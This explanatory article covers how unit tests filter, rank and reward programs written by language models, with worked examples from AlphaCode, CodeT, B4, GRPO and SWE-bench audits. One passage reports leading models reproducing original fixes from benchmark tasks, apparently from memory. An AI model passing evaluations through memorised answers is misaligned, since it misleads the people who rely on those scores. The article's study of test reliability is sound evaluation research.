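# Unit tests as filters and as rewards for code-generating models

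## How tests judge programs, and where the verdict is used

A unit test is a small check that runs a program on a given input and compares the output with an expected result. Programmers have used such tests for decades to catch mistakes in their own code. Developers of language models now use them on code that the models write, to pick a working program out of many attempts and to train the models to write better ones.

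A language model writes a program one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so repeated runs on the same task tend to give different programs, called candidates. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, measured how much extra candidates help. They tested Codex, an early code-writing system from OpenAI, on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one candidate per problem, and when it produced 100 per problem, at least one passed the tests on 70.2%. Both figures are dated, but the gap between them explains the interest in tests as a way to find the working program that is often among the candidates.

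### Running the tests

*LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) splits a test into a setup, an input and an oracle, which decides whether the program's behavior is acceptable. For a function that adds two numbers, there is no setup, the input might be 2 and 3, and the oracle checks that the result equals 5. The candidate program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because nobody has read the code and it could delete files or open network connections. The candidate passes if it returns 5 and fails if it returns anything else, crashes or runs past a time limit, so the outcome is a single bit.

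Run every candidate on every test and the bits fill a table, the pass matrix. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, give a small one for the task "return the sum of a and b", with four programs and five tests that models might plausibly produce:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Program B (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
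| Program C (wrong) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Program D (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

Whoever chooses a program sees only the ones and zeros, not the words in brackets. Here a wrong program has the best pass rate, because tests 4 and 5 expect wrong answers.

A test is *sound* if its expected result is right, so that a correct program passes it. Tests 1, 2 and 3 are all sound. A test is *discriminating* if some plausible wrong program fails it. Programs C and D both fail test 1, and only D fails test 2. Test 3 is not discriminating, because every program passes it.

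Measuring both properties requires a pool of correct programs and a pool of wrong ones, and *SWEPatchTest* (2026) grades generated test suites this way. Discrimination seems to be harder to achieve. In *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) selected wrong contest submissions to be as different from one another as possible, and tests from the best method they tried rejected only about 60% of them. In *ProgramBench* (2026), a trivially incorrect dummy program passed 18.5% of generated tests on average, or 3.7% after an automatic checker had made the test-writing model revise its weakest assertions.

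The matrix also gives a bound on how many tests a task needs. Luo and colleagues write 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and take the rank of the matrix, the number of columns that are linearly independent. Suppose the rank is 8 and the suite has 100 tests. Pick 8 independent columns. Every other column is a weighted sum of those 8, so a program with zeros in all 8 has zeros everywhere. Those 8 tests therefore reject every program in the matrix that the full 100 reject. (The guarantee covers only the programs in the matrix; a new one may fail in a new way.)

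### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

Take the task "return the largest number in a list" and this program:

```python
def largest(xs):
    return xs[-1]
```

Suppose a program should return the largest item in a list but returns the last item instead. If the suite checks only that `[1, 2, 3]` gives 3 and `[5]` gives 5, the result is a *false pass*, meaning that a wrong program passes every test used to judge it. Adding a test that `[3, 1, 2]` gives 3 would expose the error, because the program would return 2.

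Now a correct program:

```python
def largest(xs):
    return max(xs)
```

A *false failure* is a correct program that fails at least one test used to judge it. For example, a test might expect an empty list to give 0, although the task never mentioned empty lists. A program that calls Python's `max` on the list would fail this test because `max` raises an error when the list is empty.

If a candidate has to pass every test, an extra test can turn a pass into a failure but never the reverse. Adding tests can therefore remove false passes, but it can also create false failures. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, faced this problem when they added 430,215 correctness tests to a collection of contest problems. When a supposedly correct human solution failed a new test, the test, the solution's label or the problem itself could be at fault.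 They kept only tests where the human solutions agreed on the output, accepting that this would discard some good material.

How common the two errors are depends a lot on the kind of task. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, where a model must write a patch (a change to existing code) and hidden tests judge it. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote a formal specification for each issue and looked for inputs on which a patch violated it. They found such inputs for about a quarter of the Claude Opus 4.8 patches that passed every hidden test. The rate looks far lower on contest-style problems. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) resubmitted 216 test-passing patches to the official judge of the programming site LeetCode, which rejected 4 of them (1.85%). Part of this difference is probably real, since contest problems state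 exactly what a program must do. Part of it comes from how errors were detected, because LeetCode's judge is itself a test suite and can miss errors that a formal specification would catch.

The best evidence on false failures is an audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently, and 59.4% of the tasks had material flaws in their tests or description. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, the tests for one task from the Python tool pylint import a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the task description, so a valid fix that uses a different name fails on the import. Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests for features that the description left out. OpenAI had picked tasks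 on which the model struggled, so these shares do not apply to the whole benchmark, but even if every unaudited task were fine, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes developer-written tests on this family of benchmarks as necessary but insufficient, meaning that a correct patch must pass them but an incorrect one may pass too. The audit suggests that correct patches can also fail. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests accept incomplete fixes.

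### Four uses of the same matrix

Once the matrix exists, people do four different things with it.

- **Discard candidates when answering.** The system draws many programs, throws out those that fail, and returns a survivor. On a set of contest problems called APPS, Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 Codex candidates per task and kept those that passed the three example tests printed in the task description. On the introductory problems, the chance that a single draw was correct rose from 4.14% to 22.78%.
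- **Rank candidates.** The system computes a score for each program from the matrix and returns the top one. With N candidates this is best-of-N.
- **Choose examples for fine-tuning.** The developer keeps programs that pass and trains the model further on them, as if a person had written them.
- **Set rewards in reinforcement learning.** The developer converts each program's results into a number, and training pushes the model toward programs with high numbers.

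These uses draw on different amounts of information. A hard filter, whether it picks answers or training examples, uses only a pass or a fail. If it requires a program to pass every test, it rejects one that fails a single test in a hundred just as it rejects one that fails all hundred. A ranking uses the order of the scores but ignores the gaps between them. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) makes this point about a training objective modeled on best-of-N, which stays the same under any strictly increasing change to the rewards. Reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the rewards to compute the update.

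### From test results to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a program, a harness runs it on hidden tests, and the result determines a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of well-rewarded programs slightly more probable and those of badly rewarded programs slightly less probable.

The algorithm needs some standard for "well-rewarded". Passing 60% of the tests may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the reward it should expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which compares each program with others that the model wrote for the same task. It works like this:

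1. Sample a group of N programs for one task. DeepSeekMath used 64 samples per question, on mathematics. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, used 16.
2. Run the tests and compute a reward rᵢ for each program i.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward μ and divide by its standard deviation σ. The result is the advantage:

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

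   where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
4. Raise the probability of programs with a positive advantage and lower that of programs with a negative one, more strongly the larger the advantage. The full method also limits how far one update can move the probabilities.

Every token in a program gets the same advantage, so a good line in a failing program is penalized along with the rest. If all N programs get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

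Suppose three programs pass 20%, 60% and 100% of their tests, and the reward is either the pass rate or its square (ignoring ε):

| | Program X | Program Y | Program Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate as reward | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Advantage | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Squared pass rate as reward | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| Advantage | −1.07 | −0.27 | 1.34 |

Squaring the pass rate still ranks Z above Y and Y above X, and a filter that requires every test to pass still keeps only Z. But training with the plain pass rate made Y neither more nor less likely, while training with the squared one makes it less likely. How much partial credit to give therefore matters in training, even when it doesn't change the ranking.

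Rescaling the rewards changes the advantages only if the rescaling is nonlinear. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant a and adding b leaves the advantages unchanged, as *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows. The mean μ becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation σ becomes aσ, so the new advantage, (arᵢ + b − aμ − b) / aσ, equals the old one, (rᵢ − μ) / σ. For example, giving ten points per solved task instead of one has no effect.

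Dividing by σ can penalize a near miss more than a plainly wrong answer. If eleven programs in a group of twelve pass all 100 tests and the twelfth passes 99, the twelfth gets an advantage of −√11, or −3.32, and would get the same however small the shortfall. *ViRA* (2026) contrasts this with a group in which half the answers are right, where a plainly wrong answer gets only −1. Some researchers have proposed dropping the division for this sort of reason, though the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes a drawback. Tasks on which nearly all samples fail and a few succeed then count for less, and those may be the most instructive ones. Without the division, the overall scale of the rewards also matters again.

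*DeepSeekMath* also describes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the same terms. Both give each sampled program a coefficient that determines how strongly it affects training. Fine-tuning on programs that passed the tests gives those programs a coefficient of 1 and the rest 0, so failed programs have no effect. GRPO also uses negative coefficients, so the model learns to avoid failed programs.

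### Scoring the model: pass@k

Most experiments in this field report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs is correct. The obvious way to estimate it is to draw k programs and see whether one passes, but that is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c programs that pass every test, and compute for each task

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

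where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all k-sized subsets that contain no passing program. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. With n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5, there are 21 failing subsets out of 252, so pass@5 is 0.92. A tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate, 0.3, and compute 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 0.83. The shortcut is too low on average, while the subset formula is unbiased.

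In these scores, "correct" means "passed the tests", so every false pass counts as a success. Pass@k is also realistic only if there is a way to identify a correct program among the k. When a fine-tuned version of Codex generated 100 programs for each HumanEval problem, choosing by the unit tests themselves solved 77.5% of the problems, while choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%.

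### Who writes the tests

People wrote the tests in the older benchmarks. Contest authors write tests to cover every legal input, which takes a lot of work. Software developers usually write tests to check one particular change, and OpenAI blames this habit for many of the overly strict tests it found in its audit.

Models now write tests in bulk. Chambon and colleagues had a model write ten input generators per problem and sampled 15 tests from each. The weak point of such tests is the expected result. Liang and colleagues warn that if a tool repairs a failing test by copying in whatever the program returned, it can hide the fault the test was meant to find. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) examined 261,566 model-written tests and found two clusters, one that most programs pass and one that most programs fail. A test in the second cluster may check a difficult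 edge case or may be wrong, and the failure rate alone is not enough to tell which.

The newest source is the adversarial test generator, a model that developers train or prompt to write tests that make candidates fail.

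## Accepting or rejecting programs by their test results

A hard filter can pick out a rare correct program from thousands of wrong ones, and running a test takes far less work than reading code. But the filter also accepts wrong programs that pass the tests, and generating more candidates doesn't fix this.

### AlphaCode: a million programs, ten submissions

Contest sites such as Codeforces usually print an example test or two with each problem and judge submissions on hidden tests. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, built a system around this arrangement. For each problem, AlphaCode did the following:

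1. Draw up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++, while varying the topic tags and difficulty rating in the prompt so that the programs differ.
2. Run every program on the example tests and discard those that fail.
3. Have a second model write new test inputs, run the survivors on them, and group programs that give the same outputs. Nobody needs to know the right outputs for this step.
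4. Submit one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten.

The example tests removed more than 99% of the programs. With the largest model, 0.73% passed on average, which still leaves about 7,300 out of a million. On about one problem in thirteen, no program passed. Grouping kept the system from wasting submissions on programs that differ only in wording. Submitting from the largest group first worked best, perhaps because correct programs tend to behave alike, while programs can be wrong in many ways.

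With ten submissions per problem, the best version solved 21.0% of a validation set when it drew 1,000 programs and 34.2% when it drew a million. When the system skipped the filter and picked its ten submissions at random, drawing more programs made no difference. Extra sampling therefore helped only because of the filter, and even then each further gain of a few percentage points took ten times as many programs.

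Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor to AlphaCode with the same basic design and a stronger generator. The example tests now removed about 95% of the programs, leaving about 50,000 per problem. A scoring model then chose one program from each of the ten largest groups. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 contest problems, while the original solved 25%. It needed about 100 programs per problem to match the original's results with a million, and most of that gain presumably came from the stronger generator.

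Li and colleagues also measured how often incorrect programs passed the tests. They took 50 problems that a smaller model had apparently solved and read one accepted program for each. When they used only the tests scraped from Codeforces, 62% of the accepted programs were wrong. They then made more tests by altering existing inputs, keeping an altered input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it, and dropped problems that still had too few tests. These changes reduced the share of wrong programs to 4%, but 46% were either wrong or too slow for the contest's time limit.

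### The ceiling on resampling

The contest's judge could make the final decision on AlphaCode's programs, but most people who want a program have only some tests. The natural procedure is then *resampling*, which means drawing programs one at a time until one passes the tests, and returning that program.

Let p be the chance that a drawn program is correct and f the chance that a wrong program passes. Suppose for now that correct programs always pass. Each draw has three possible outcomes:

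- The program is correct and passes, with probability p.
- The program is wrong and passes, with probability (1 − p)f.
- The program is wrong and fails, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f), and the loop continues.

A failed draw has no effect on the next one. Whenever the loop stops, the odds between a correct program and a false pass are therefore the same, and

P(correct | pass) = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

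The number of draws doesn't appear in this formula. Drawing more programs makes it more likely that at least one passes, but doesn't change the probability that a passing program is correct. If p is 10% and f is 5%, that probability is 69%, however many programs are drawn. Better tests raise it by lowering f, and a better model raises it by increasing p. For example, cutting f to 2.5% raises the probability to 82%.

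Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact version for a limited number of draws and for tests that sometimes reject correct programs. If a correct program passes with probability t, a single draw passes with probability s = tp + (1 − p)f. The chance of ending up with a correct program after at most N draws is

(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The fraction tp / s is the ceiling, and the rest of the formula is the chance that at least one program passes. False failures (a low t) hurt most when draws are few, because there may be no other correct program to accept. In one of Iyengar's experiments, an AI judge rather than a test suite screened a single patch per issue on SWE-bench Verified, and the share of issues solved fell from 32.5% to 25.1%. False passes do little harm when draws are few. Iyengar proves that they lower the success rate by at most N times f, so with f at 1%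 and five draws the loss is at most five percentage points. With many draws, false failures matter less and false passes set the limit.

The formula also implies that drawing more programs after one has passed is a waste. On a set of contest problems, stopping at the first program that passed was about as successful as using the whole budget, and used 5–25% less.

### Why accuracy can fall as draws increase

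The share of passing programs that are correct stays fixed on any one task, but it can drop over a mixture of tasks. Suppose half the tasks are like task A, where 50% of sampled programs are correct, and half are like task B, where 1% are. On both kinds of task, 5% of wrong programs pass.

With one draw per task, the filter returns a correct program for task A 50% of the time and an incorrect one that passes the tests 2.5% of the time. For task B, these rates are 1% and 4.95%. Otherwise, the filter returns nothing. Across both tasks, 87% of the returned programs are correct (0.51 / 0.5845). With unlimited draws, the filter always returns a program for each task. That program is correct 95% of the time for A and 17% of the time for B, an average of 56%.

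For 1,000 tasks of each kind, the numbers run like this:

| Draws allowed per task | Correct programs returned | False passes returned | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 510 | 75 | 87% |
| 2 | 757 | 133 | 85% |
| 4 | 940 | 226 | 81% |
| 20 | 1,071 | 636 | 63% |
| Unlimited | 1,120 | 880 | 56% |

The number of correct programs never falls as the number of draws increases, but the number of wrong ones can rise faster. Going from 20 draws to an unlimited number adds 49 correct programs and 244 wrong ones. The best number of draws therefore depends on how much harm a wrong program does. Four draws are best if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good (940 correct − 226 wrong = 714), and two are best if it does four times as much harm.

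### Measuring the ceiling on real models

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, looked for this ceiling in models including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and several older ones. They used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many extra tests to two collections of short Python tasks. They filtered programs with the original tests and judged correctness with the extended suite. A false pass was a program that passed the original tests but failed an extended one. For example, one task asks for only the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also rounded them down to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because those contained only whole numbers.

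The researchers collected at least 200 programs per task and model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. They removed tasks that looked broken, including 28 MBPP+ tasks where every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones.

Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests, and the relationship was close to linear. If a strong model's single draw is correct more often than a weak model's passing programs are, the weak model can't match its accuracy however many programs it draws. Several models failed to match one draw from GPT-4o for this reason. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. This fits the formula, in which the ceiling rises to 100% as f goes to zero.

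Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that pass because the tests are incomplete. Later evidence suggests the opposite. Iyengar measured f itself, the chance that a wrong program passes, for 17 models on HumanEval+. It rose with capability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A stronger model's mistakes are probably more often near misses. Iyengar presents this as a replication of the 2024 result, but the two studies use "false positive rate" for different quantities.

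Both results can hold at once. Suppose a weak model writes 1,000 programs, of which 10% are correct, and 1.5% of the wrong ones pass the tests. Then 100 correct programs and about 14 wrong ones pass, so 12% of the passing programs are wrong. Now suppose a strong model also writes 1,000 programs, of which 85% are correct, and 31% of the wrong ones pass. Then 850 correct programs and about 47 wrong ones pass, so only 5% of the passing programs are wrong. The strong model's wrong programs are about twenty times as likely to pass, but it writes far fewer of them. The weak model's passing programs are therefore probably wrong more often because it writes so few correct ones, not because its mistakes are harder to catch.

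Iyengar reused programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released, so the strongest model on HumanEval+ is again GPT-4o. The ceiling follows from algebra and applies to any model, but its level for current models depends on the tasks and their tests. In the SWE-Proof result from the previous section, about a quarter of the test-passing patches from Claude Opus 4.8 violated a formal specification, which suggests that the ceiling still matters for changes to large codebases.

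### When a false pass has a cost

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many draws to allow if wrong programs do harm. They scored a correct program as +1, no answer as 0, and a wrong program that passed the tests as a loss of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They did not penalize computation. With a loss of 4, the best limit was five draws or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. With a high enough loss, it was best not to draw at all.

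The limit is low because each failure is evidence that the task is hard. The paper includes a simple model of this with values taken from Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with 87% of draws correct, and 42% are hard, with 13% correct. A quarter of wrong programs pass. Working through the probabilities:

| Draw | Chance that the task is hard | Chance of a correct program | Chance of a false pass |
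|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| Second, after one failure | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| Third, after two failures | 97% | 15% | 21% |

If a false pass does as much harm as a correct program does good, the third draw does more harm than good on average, so it is better to stop after two. If a false pass does twice that much harm, even the second draw isn't worth making.

These limits shouldn't be taken as general advice. The share of false passes climbed steeply with extra draws for Llama 3.1 70B but much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so more draws are worthwhile for those models when a false pass does little harm. The researchers found no explanation for the difference. They also had no data on the actual harm from false passes, which presumably ranges from almost none for a throwaway script to a great deal for a security flaw. Setting some limit is still useful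 in general, because a system that can return nothing after a few failures avoids many of the false passes that a system with no limit would return.

When the researchers asked for particular naming styles, line lengths or comments, false passes also followed those instructions less often than correct programs did.

### Running a few tests first

Better tests raise the accuracy that filtering can reach, but running a large suite on every candidate is slow. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026) studied a compromise called *staged filtering*. The system runs a few tests on every candidate, discards those that fail, and passes the rest to a slower or more discerning judge. In their study, the judge was a reward model, a neural network that predicts whether a program is correct by reading it rather than running it.

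They drew 128 programs per problem from Qwen 2.5 Coder models and measured how often the top choice among 64 of them was correct. These are the results on contest problems for the version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters and a reward model with 1.5 billion:

| Method | Top choice correct | Programs checked per second |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 6.3% | 23 |
| Ten tests, then the most common surviving program | 17.1% | 121 |
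| Ten tests, then the reward model | 18.1% | 66 |
| Full test suite | 20.7% | 3 |

Filtering with the ten tests accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the reward model gains one percentage point over choosing the most common program that passes them, and nearly halves the speed. On HumanEval, the reward model lowered accuracy slightly, from 92.5% to 90.1%. It tended to give high scores to programs with tiny errors, such as Python's `/` where `//` was needed. These programs look almost identical to correct code, but running them immediately exposes the error.

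Ten tests removed 90–97% of candidates on the contest problems, yet apparently more than half of the survivors were still wrong. Orlanski and colleagues report a "false positive rate" of 86.3% after one test and 60.1% after ten for programs from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For a model with 3 billion, the rate fell from 79.6% to 51.2%. The rate is presumably the share of survivors that are wrong, because ten tests could not have removed 90% of candidates if 60% of all wrong programs had survived.

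The choice of which ten tests to use made little difference. Results from random sets of ten varied by only four or five percentage points, and the researchers conclude that wrong programs tend to fail broadly rather than on one special case. This is true of the wrong programs that a small filter catches, but those that get through are more likely to fail only on special cases, and catching them takes a fuller suite.

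The researchers suggest running the full suite on the survivors, though they did not test this. If a program must pass every test to be accepted, this loses no accuracy, because a program that fails one of the first ten tests would fail the full suite anyway. With 128 candidates and 200 tests, running everything takes 25,600 test runs. If ten tests leave nine survivors, the staged version takes 1,280 runs plus 9 × 190, or 2,990. Stopping each program at its first failure takes even fewer runs.

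The 20.7% for the full suite is the best possible score by definition, because the experiment counts a program as correct if it passes the full suite. Any incorrect programs that pass it go undetected. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) gives an example of such a program, which passed a contest benchmark's tests but failed on a newly generated input.

### Comparing whole models

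Coding benchmarks use the same hard filter to compare models rather than programs. A model's score is the share of tasks on which its program passes every test, so false passes raise the score and false failures lower it.

More thorough test suites can change both models' scores and their ranking. In 2023 Jiawei Liu and colleagues released EvalPlus, which includes HumanEval+, a benchmark with about 80 times as many tests as the original HumanEval. Scores fell by up to 28.9%, and two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, overtook ChatGPT, which had beaten both on the original tests. Scores can also mislead when a system filters its answers with the benchmark's own tests. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would not have seen the gap between weak and strong models if they had used the original tests for both filtering and scoring.

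OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found the opposite fault in many of the tests, which rejected correct solutions. For one task from the mathematics library SymPy, the developers had fixed three bugs in a single change. The benchmark's tests check all three fixes, but the task description mentions only one bug. Models often fixed the described bug and failed the tests.

Overly strict tests distort comparisons between models because they favor models that were trained on the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. For some tasks, all the leading models that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix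 or details of the task description word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The research group Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "flawed".

SWE-Bench Pro has similar problems. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, based on an automated check that flagged 27.4% and human reviewers who flagged 34.1%. Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, had an AI judge read the patches and compare its conclusions with the test results. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* (2026), SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, while DeepSWE's rates were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve has an interest in that result, and the sample was only 30 tasks from each benchmark.

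Errors of that size can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model truly solves 70% of tasks and another 60%. If the tests reject 24% of correct patches and accept 8.5% of wrong ones, the models score 56% and 49%, which is a smaller gap but still in the right order. Now suppose the weaker model has memorized some of the names that the tests require, so the tests reject only 10% of its correct patches. It then scores 57% and ranks above the stronger model.

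Reviewers disagree about which fault is more common. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random tasks, found that tests were most often too lenient. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so neither checks this case. The audit's finding doesn't necessarily contradict Datacurve's figures, because an audit of tasks counts every weak test, while an audit of runs counts a weak test only when it accepts a model's wrong patch.

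False failures are also easy to mistake for failures of the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) lists 28 defects that its researchers found in their own test suite. Of these, 24 made the suite reject correct work and 2 made it accept incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case.

Even a sound and thorough suite measures only what its tests can check. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to accept them. They would have rejected many that passed the tests. Maintainers can object to style or design as well as to bugs, so a rejection does not always mean the tests gave a false pass.

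## Ranking programs when the tests may be wrong

When a model writes the tests, some of them expect wrong answers. A correct program fails any such test, so if programs must pass every test, a single wrong test is enough to reject every correct program. If each test independently has a 90% chance of being correct, a suite of 20 tests is entirely correct only 12% of the time, and a suite of 100 almost never.

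The matrix of four programs and five tests in the first section shows this on a small scale. No program passes all five tests, so the filter returns nothing. With only tests 3 and 4, it would do worse and return only the two wrong programs, because both correct programs fail test 4.

Ranking doesn't require a program to pass every test, so an unsound test lowers a correct program's score but doesn't remove the program. This works as long as incorrect programs lose more points.

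### Counting passes and counting agreement

The simplest score is the number of tests a program passes. On the small matrix it picks program C, which is wrong.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, proposed a score that also uses agreement between programs. CodeT puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into one group, multiplies the number of programs in the group by the number of tests they pass, and returns a program from the group with the highest product:

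| Group | Tests passed | Pass count | CodeT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (correct) | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| C (wrong) | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| D (wrong) | 3, 4 | 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

CodeT picks the correct pair. Like AlphaCode's grouping, the method relies on wrong programs being wrong in different ways.

In the original experiments, the same model wrote the programs and the tests. To get tests, the researchers gave it the task description, an empty function and the beginning of an `assert` statement to complete. They removed the example tests from the description so that the model couldn't copy them. With 100 programs per problem from the best Codex model, CodeT raised accuracy on HumanEval from 47.0% for a random choice to 65.8%. AlphaCode's grouping, which ignores the tests' expected results, reached 55.1%, so the expected results were useful even though nobody had checked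 them. On a harder set of contest problems, accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

Researchers still compare new methods with CodeT. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) gives CodeT up to 500 generated tests per problem on HumanEval+ and up to 100 on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems where tests take more compute to generate. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same kind of agreement as CodeT to decide which generated tests to keep when there is no reference solution.

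### When many programs share a bug

Agreement is misleading when a model makes the same mistake again and again. Take the task "return the largest number in a list" and this program:

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

Suppose that seven of ten sampled programs wrongly return 0 when every number in the input list is negative but otherwise work, and that the other three are correct. There are five tests, all sound, and only one uses a list of negative numbers. The buggy group scores 7 × 4 = 28 and the correct group 3 × 5 = 15, so CodeT returns a buggy program. Ranking programs by the number of tests they pass would select a correct one, because the correct programs pass five tests and the buggy ones pass four. CodeT would choose correctly only if more than four sevenths of the tests exposed the bug. Drawing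 more programs doesn't help, because both groups grow in proportion.

If the model makes the same mistake when it writes the tests, it expects 0 for the list of negative numbers. The buggy programs then pass all five tests and the correct ones pass four, so both methods choose a buggy program. No other way of scoring the matrix could reliably avoid this, because seven correct programs, three wrong ones and five correct tests could produce the same matrix.

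A few tests with trusted answers can settle such cases. In *DOCE*, Li, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) drew 50 programs per problem from CodeLlama 7B and compared a hard filter, a vote and the two together. The filter kept only the programs that passed the few tests supplied with each task. The vote selected the program whose outputs agreed with those of the most other programs.

| Method | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
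|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30.2% | 13.3% |
| Vote alone | 49.5% | 23.7% |
| Filter alone | 59.7% | 29.6% |
| Filter, then vote | 70.1% | 38.7% |
| Best possible choice | 76.2% | 44.1% |

After the filter, the vote came close to the best possible choice. It also kept improving as the researchers sampled more programs, while the vote without a filter improved only moderately. These results somewhat overstate how well the vote would work in practice, because it used the inputs of the final scoring tests (though not their expected outputs), and a real user wouldn't have those inputs.

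### B4: estimating what is correct

Pass counting and CodeT are both rules of thumb. In *B4*, the 2024 paper that supplied the small matrix, Chen and colleagues asked what the best possible rule would be if all one had was the matrix. They assumed that four unknown rates produce it:

- θx, the chance that a program is correct
- θy, the chance that a test is sound
- θ1, the chance that a wrong program passes a sound test
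- θ0, the chance that a wrong program passes an unsound test

Correct programs pass every sound test and fail every unsound one, so they all have the same row in the matrix. The model also assumes that programs and tests are correct or incorrect independently of one another, and that whether a wrong program passes a test depends only on chance and on whether the test is sound. The researchers acknowledge that this last assumption rules out shared bugs.

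B4 takes each group of programs with identical rows in turn and supposes that these programs are the correct ones, the tests they pass are the sound ones, and everything else is wrong. It then calculates how probable the matrix would be. The rates are unknown, so B4 averages over their possible values. If a rate t could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, then the average probability of one particular sequence with s passes and f failures is

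B(s + 1, f + 1) = ∫₀¹ tˢ(1 − t)ᶠ dt

This is the Beta function, and the score multiplies four of them, one per rate:

B(n₁ + 1, m₁ − n₁ + 1) × B(n₀ + 1, m₀ − n₀ + β) × B(nx + a, N − nx + 1) × B(ny + a, M − ny + 1)

Of the N programs and M tests, the group has nx programs, which pass ny tests. The programs outside the group pass n₁ of their m₁ runs on the supposedly sound tests and n₀ of their m₀ runs on the others. The constants β and a express priors, which are beliefs held before seeing the matrix. A large β expresses the belief that wrong programs rarely pass unsound tests, which is plausible because passing one requires a flaw that matches the test's mistake. A large a favors groups with many programs and many passed tests, much as CodeT does.

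For the group of A and B, nx is 2 and ny is 3. The other two programs pass 3 of 6 runs on tests 1 to 3, and 3 of 4 runs on tests 4 and 5. With β and a both set to 10, the group's score is 1.20 × 10⁻¹². Program C scores 1.15 × 10⁻¹³ and D scores 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁵, so B4 picks the correct pair, A and B, with a score about ten times that of C.

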